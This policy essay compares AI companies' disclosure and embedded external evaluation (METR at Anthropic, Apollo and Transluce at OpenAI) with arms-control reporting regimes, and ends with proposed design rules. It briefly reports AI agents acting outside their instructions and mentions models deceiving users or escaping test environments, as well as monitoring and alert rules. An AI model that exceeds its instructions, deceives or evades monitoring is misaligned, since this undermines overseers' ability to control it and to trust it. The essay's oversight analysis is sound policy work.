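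An AI company that doesn't report on its models hides less than a government that doesn't report on its arms, because anyone can test a model once it is released, whereas Saudi Arabia's neighbours cannot test its tanks. But outsiders cannot test models that a company is still training or uses only internally. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of a finished model could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The most important missing reports are probably about unreleased models, and even companies that publish a great deal say little about those.

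### What companies leave out

Governments tended to report what rivals could already see and to withhold what would change rivals' plans. The closest match in AI is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The problem Coe and Vaynman describe also arises in this commercial setting, because the evidence that would let the public judge the risk would also help a competitor.

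A company can also publish a defensible figure that gives readers too little information. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic expressed more doubt. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic suspected that this was too high, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

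Governments would probably be even more secretive about military AI. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, lists system cards among the confidence-building measures that others have proposed, but doubts that rival states would publish them, because a card would show an adversary where a system fails. He would start with measures that reveal less. If a state puts AI-guided drones on its border, its neighbours may care more about why than about how well the software works. OSCE states set a precedent between 2013 and 2016, when they adopted 16 voluntary cyber security measures, including exchanging doctrines and reporting vulnerabilities.

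An AI developer could similarly report where it lets its models act, with what permissions, and what share of that activity it monitors, without disclosing how it trains them. Much of the risk depends on these controls. The figures would have to be fairly general, because a detailed account of what the monitors miss would help anyone trying to evade them.

So companies do withhold what matters most, but their terms for outside evaluators have not become more secretive. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found, according to the online post *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. It can now publish its findings, disclose that Anthropic has redacted something, and say whether the findings depended on the redacted material. By contrast, Britain's returns left out the missiles for Saudi Arabia without telling readers.

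### Who could contradict a company

Researchers could check the Register because each transfer involves two governments and because SIPRI kept its own records. A safety test has no second party to report it, so in this respect AI disclosure is closer to the military spending return, where only one government knows the figures. Four groups could still act as a second source for AI companies' tests.

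Cloud providers know how much computing a developer rents and when, so they could verify some of its claims, though this approach has no track record. A provider could have confirmed the dates and extent of OpenAI's August pause, which outsiders had to take on trust. But usage figures don't show how a model behaves. Confirmation would also be less independent for Google, which runs its own data centres, and for developers whose providers have invested in them.

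Customers and bystanders see what reaches the outside world, which can be a good deal. From late August 2026, cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions came to light every week or two, as Сизов reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Customers and bystanders are less useful for detecting what a company keeps inside its own systems.

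Evaluators come closest to SIPRI's role. METR reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about automated research and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR wrote that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An outsider with only the company's report could not have checked the conclusion against that other evidence.

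An AI company's staff know the most about it, and some have spoken publicly after leaving, but evaluators cannot always use what current employees tell them. Apollo Research, one of the groups now working inside OpenAI, may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule protects against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what Apollo can publish from the best-informed sources.

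### Thresholds that rest on an estimate

Armies stayed below the notification threshold either by holding smaller exercises, as West German planners apparently did in 1987, or by declaring a small number of troops for a very large exercise, as Russia did in 2021.

AI companies are more likely to repeat the Russian case, because they sell capability. A company has little reason to build a weaker model to stay below a threshold, but it has some reason to prefer the lower of two plausible estimates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. There is no evidence that Anthropic deliberately lowered its estimate, and it shared its doubts with METR. But a threshold on an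 uncertain quantity lets even an honest company take no action when it may already have crossed it.

Suppose a rule takes effect when AI doubles the speed of research, and the best estimate of the speedup is 1.97 with a standard error of 0.2 (an invented figure). There is then about a 44 per cent chance that the true value is above 2, but a company going by its best estimate need not act. If the rule instead required the company to act unless it was 95 per cent sure that the true value was below 2, it would have to act at any estimate above about 1.67. OpenAI voluntarily did something like this in August, when it tightened its safeguards on Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, but other companies need not do the same.

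### Figures without a shared measure

The Register recorded numbers of tanks, but governments never agreed how many were too many. AI presents nearly the opposite problem, since most people agree that a model should not deceive its users or break out of its test environment, but nobody can reliably measure how likely it is to do so. Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in a letter of 29 November that no known method ensures that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

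Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because they do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. The figures they publish on the same subject are also hard to compare. To show how much AI is helping to build AI, OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding equity, while Anthropic estimated how much faster its research was going. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has made a similar complaint about safety tests. She adds that testing the model alone may miss the effect of the software around it, which can make a weak model outperform a stronger one (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)).

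Cotra proposes publishing the evidence so that many researchers can work out what the standards should be. Anthropic's redactions are hard to reconcile with that proposal. Rules about procedure are much easier to check than claims about risk. For example, outsiders did not need a theory of misalignment to notice that OpenAI's September run outlasted the company's 30-minute limit for clearing serious alerts.

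### When attention moves on

States gradually stopped reporting to the Register as their interest faded. AI companies made their first joint promises only in 2023, so it is too early to look for a similar decline. But one promise has already shrunk. On 12 September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed the field, Sam Altman said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. The programme OpenAI announced nine weeks later was much narrower. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company presented it as fulfilling a different commitment and did not mention Altman's.

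OpenAI calls this a first phase, and Transluce, another of its evaluators, says the two intend a broader assessment in early 2027. That assessment would show that the September pledge had substance, though it was late, but without it the resemblance to the Register will be harder to dismiss.

### Courts, customers and release dates

Companies face several pressures that barely affect states. When Ukraine and Kenya sent the UN contradictory reports about 77 tanks, nobody could sue or fine either of them. A developer that makes false statements about safety risks lawsuits from investors and customers, and California can fine a large developer that does not follow its own framework. Customers can also switch to a rival, and researchers can resign. These pressures should make companies' statements more reliable than governments' reports, though they may also make them less frank, since lawyers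 who expect lawsuits will want companies to publish fewer admissions.

Competition gives AI companies a reason to release models before their system cards are ready, because a delay would lose them sales. A card published three weeks late leaves a serious gap when the next model may follow within two months. Companies can also change their own rules. The Vienna Document changes only when the participating states agree, which blocked improvements that 34 of them wanted but also kept Russia from weakening it. Anthropic needed no one else's agreement to drop its promise to unilaterally hold back training.

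A company that loses a trade secret loses money, whereas an army that reveals too much can expose its country to invasion. This difference probably matters most for how much access outsiders can get, and it may be why AI companies have let evaluators see things that no inspector under the Vienna Document would see.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work inside the company. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Three of these arrangements differ considerably in their terms.

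| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, meant to be ongoing | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Tools and offices much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and transcripts |
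| What the company can withhold | Material in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only internally |
| What the evaluator may say about it | Whether it thinks the redactions justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

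METR will also examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting, because its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers.

Anthropic's staff may talk to METR as they would to colleagues. Critics of OpenAI's programme told NPR that it falls far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such programmes exist yet and that it expects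 to deepen the relationships. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

The most damaging restriction is the ban on publishing anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will study at least one such model, and the risks of these models are the hardest for anyone else to see. The safety and security committee of OpenAI's board will get the unredacted findings, which is better than nothing, but the committee is part of OpenAI.

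Anthropic's written terms are better. It cannot veto publication, though it decides what falls within the categories it may redact. METR must have written its November assessment under different or additional terms, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. No report yet shows how much of the evidence remains after redaction under the narrower terms.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the companies and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses some of the ties, including that it works in a building that also hosts AI company staff. These ties have not stopped METR from publicly disagreeing with Anthropic about the company's survey,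 monitoring and early warning threshold. The objection about authority is stronger, because Anthropic could end METR's access, while a bank cannot dismiss its examiner.

The inspectors who checked military exercises in Europe had only two days on the ground and saw far less than METR does. But they were independent of the host because they worked for rival governments, which chose when to send them, and the host had few grounds for refusing. AI companies could not easily copy this, because an inspector from a competing company would learn the trade secrets that Anthropic redacts. An outside group avoids this problem, but the public then has to trust the group.

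Regular access also makes a later refusal more informative. Russia's refusal of inspections in January 2022 was a useful warning because Russia had accepted them before. Similarly, if an AI company admits evaluators for a year and then sends them away, the change is hard to explain innocently. Outsiders can infer little from a company that has never admitted evaluators.

### Whether voluntary steps lead to law or delay it

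The Register's drafters chose a voluntary process because it was quick and expected it to grow stronger, but it did so only a little. The European rules strengthened much more, from optional observers in 1975 to inspections that states could not refuse in 1986. AI disclosure rules have moved faster than either. Twenty months after companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, California's law required large developers to do so. Lawmakers could use a type of document that companies had already invented and tested, which is the best argument for starting voluntarily. But they also kept the main weakness of those documents, which is that each company sets its own thresholds.

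Britain is the clearest case for the opposing view, that voluntary agreements delay legislation. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law, with stronger independent oversight and duties proportionate to risk. In its November reply, the government stressed the role of existing regulators. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The principles are due in November 2027 and the bill has no timetable. The government might not have legislated by then anyway, so the case doesn't show that the agreement caused the delay, only that a government can use one to justify waiting.

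The agreement that Burnham wants is the Manchester Compact, to be concluded under Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. The Prime Minister's Office set out four guardrails in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
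- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Two of the proposal's guardrails, incident reports and independent checks, resemble features of the arms regimes that had some effect. The other two are aims that nobody yet knows how to measure, though the AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The proposal offers the institute's help to other countries and to companies that want independent evaluation.

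The G20's membership is both the Compact's main attraction and its main problem. It includes the United States and China, which are essential to any agreement on frontier AI. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), citing Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. If Downs and colleagues are right, a text that all these parties can accept within a year will probably require little of anyone. Burnham himself has conceded that governments may need to introduce safeguards before the summit.

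### Design choices and the evidence for them

These run roughly from the best supported to the most speculative.

1. Let companies send one report to several authorities. Allowing states to reuse their Arms Trade Treaty reports probably added about 16 returns to the Register for 2025. The evidence is good, but only for the number of reports.
2. Make reporting a legal duty, and specify what the public gets to see. In 2017 treaty members were up to 20 points likelier to report to the treaty than to the Register, which is fairly good evidence that a duty works. The treaty let members keep reports private, and by 2025 nearly a third of reports were.
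3. Require notice before the event. The rules that probably made some exercises smaller applied in advance, and US governments withdrew some arms sales that Congress heard of beforehand. Returns filed after delivery have no comparable record. For AI this might mean telling a regulator before a very large training run or before staff start using a new model. The arms evidence is moderate, and AI has none yet.
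4. Give outside evaluators access that the company cannot withdraw at will, and the right to publish and to describe redactions. METR's reviews show that evaluators find errors. The evidence that such scrutiny changes conduct comes mainly from inspections in Europe and one study of torture.
5. Apply a threshold unless the company can show that it is below it, and count related activities together. The exercises of 1987 and 2021 are good evidence of the problem. OpenAI's handling of Astra is the only evidence for the remedy.
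6. Publish operating rules with numbers in them, such as how quickly staff must stop a run after an alert. One incident at OpenAI shows that outsiders can check such a rule. Whether the prospect of a check makes companies follow it more closely is unknown.
7. Report the models that a company shelved, and ask cloud providers to confirm when it paused training. The present gap in the record is a reason to try both measures, but none of the regimes examined here has tested either.
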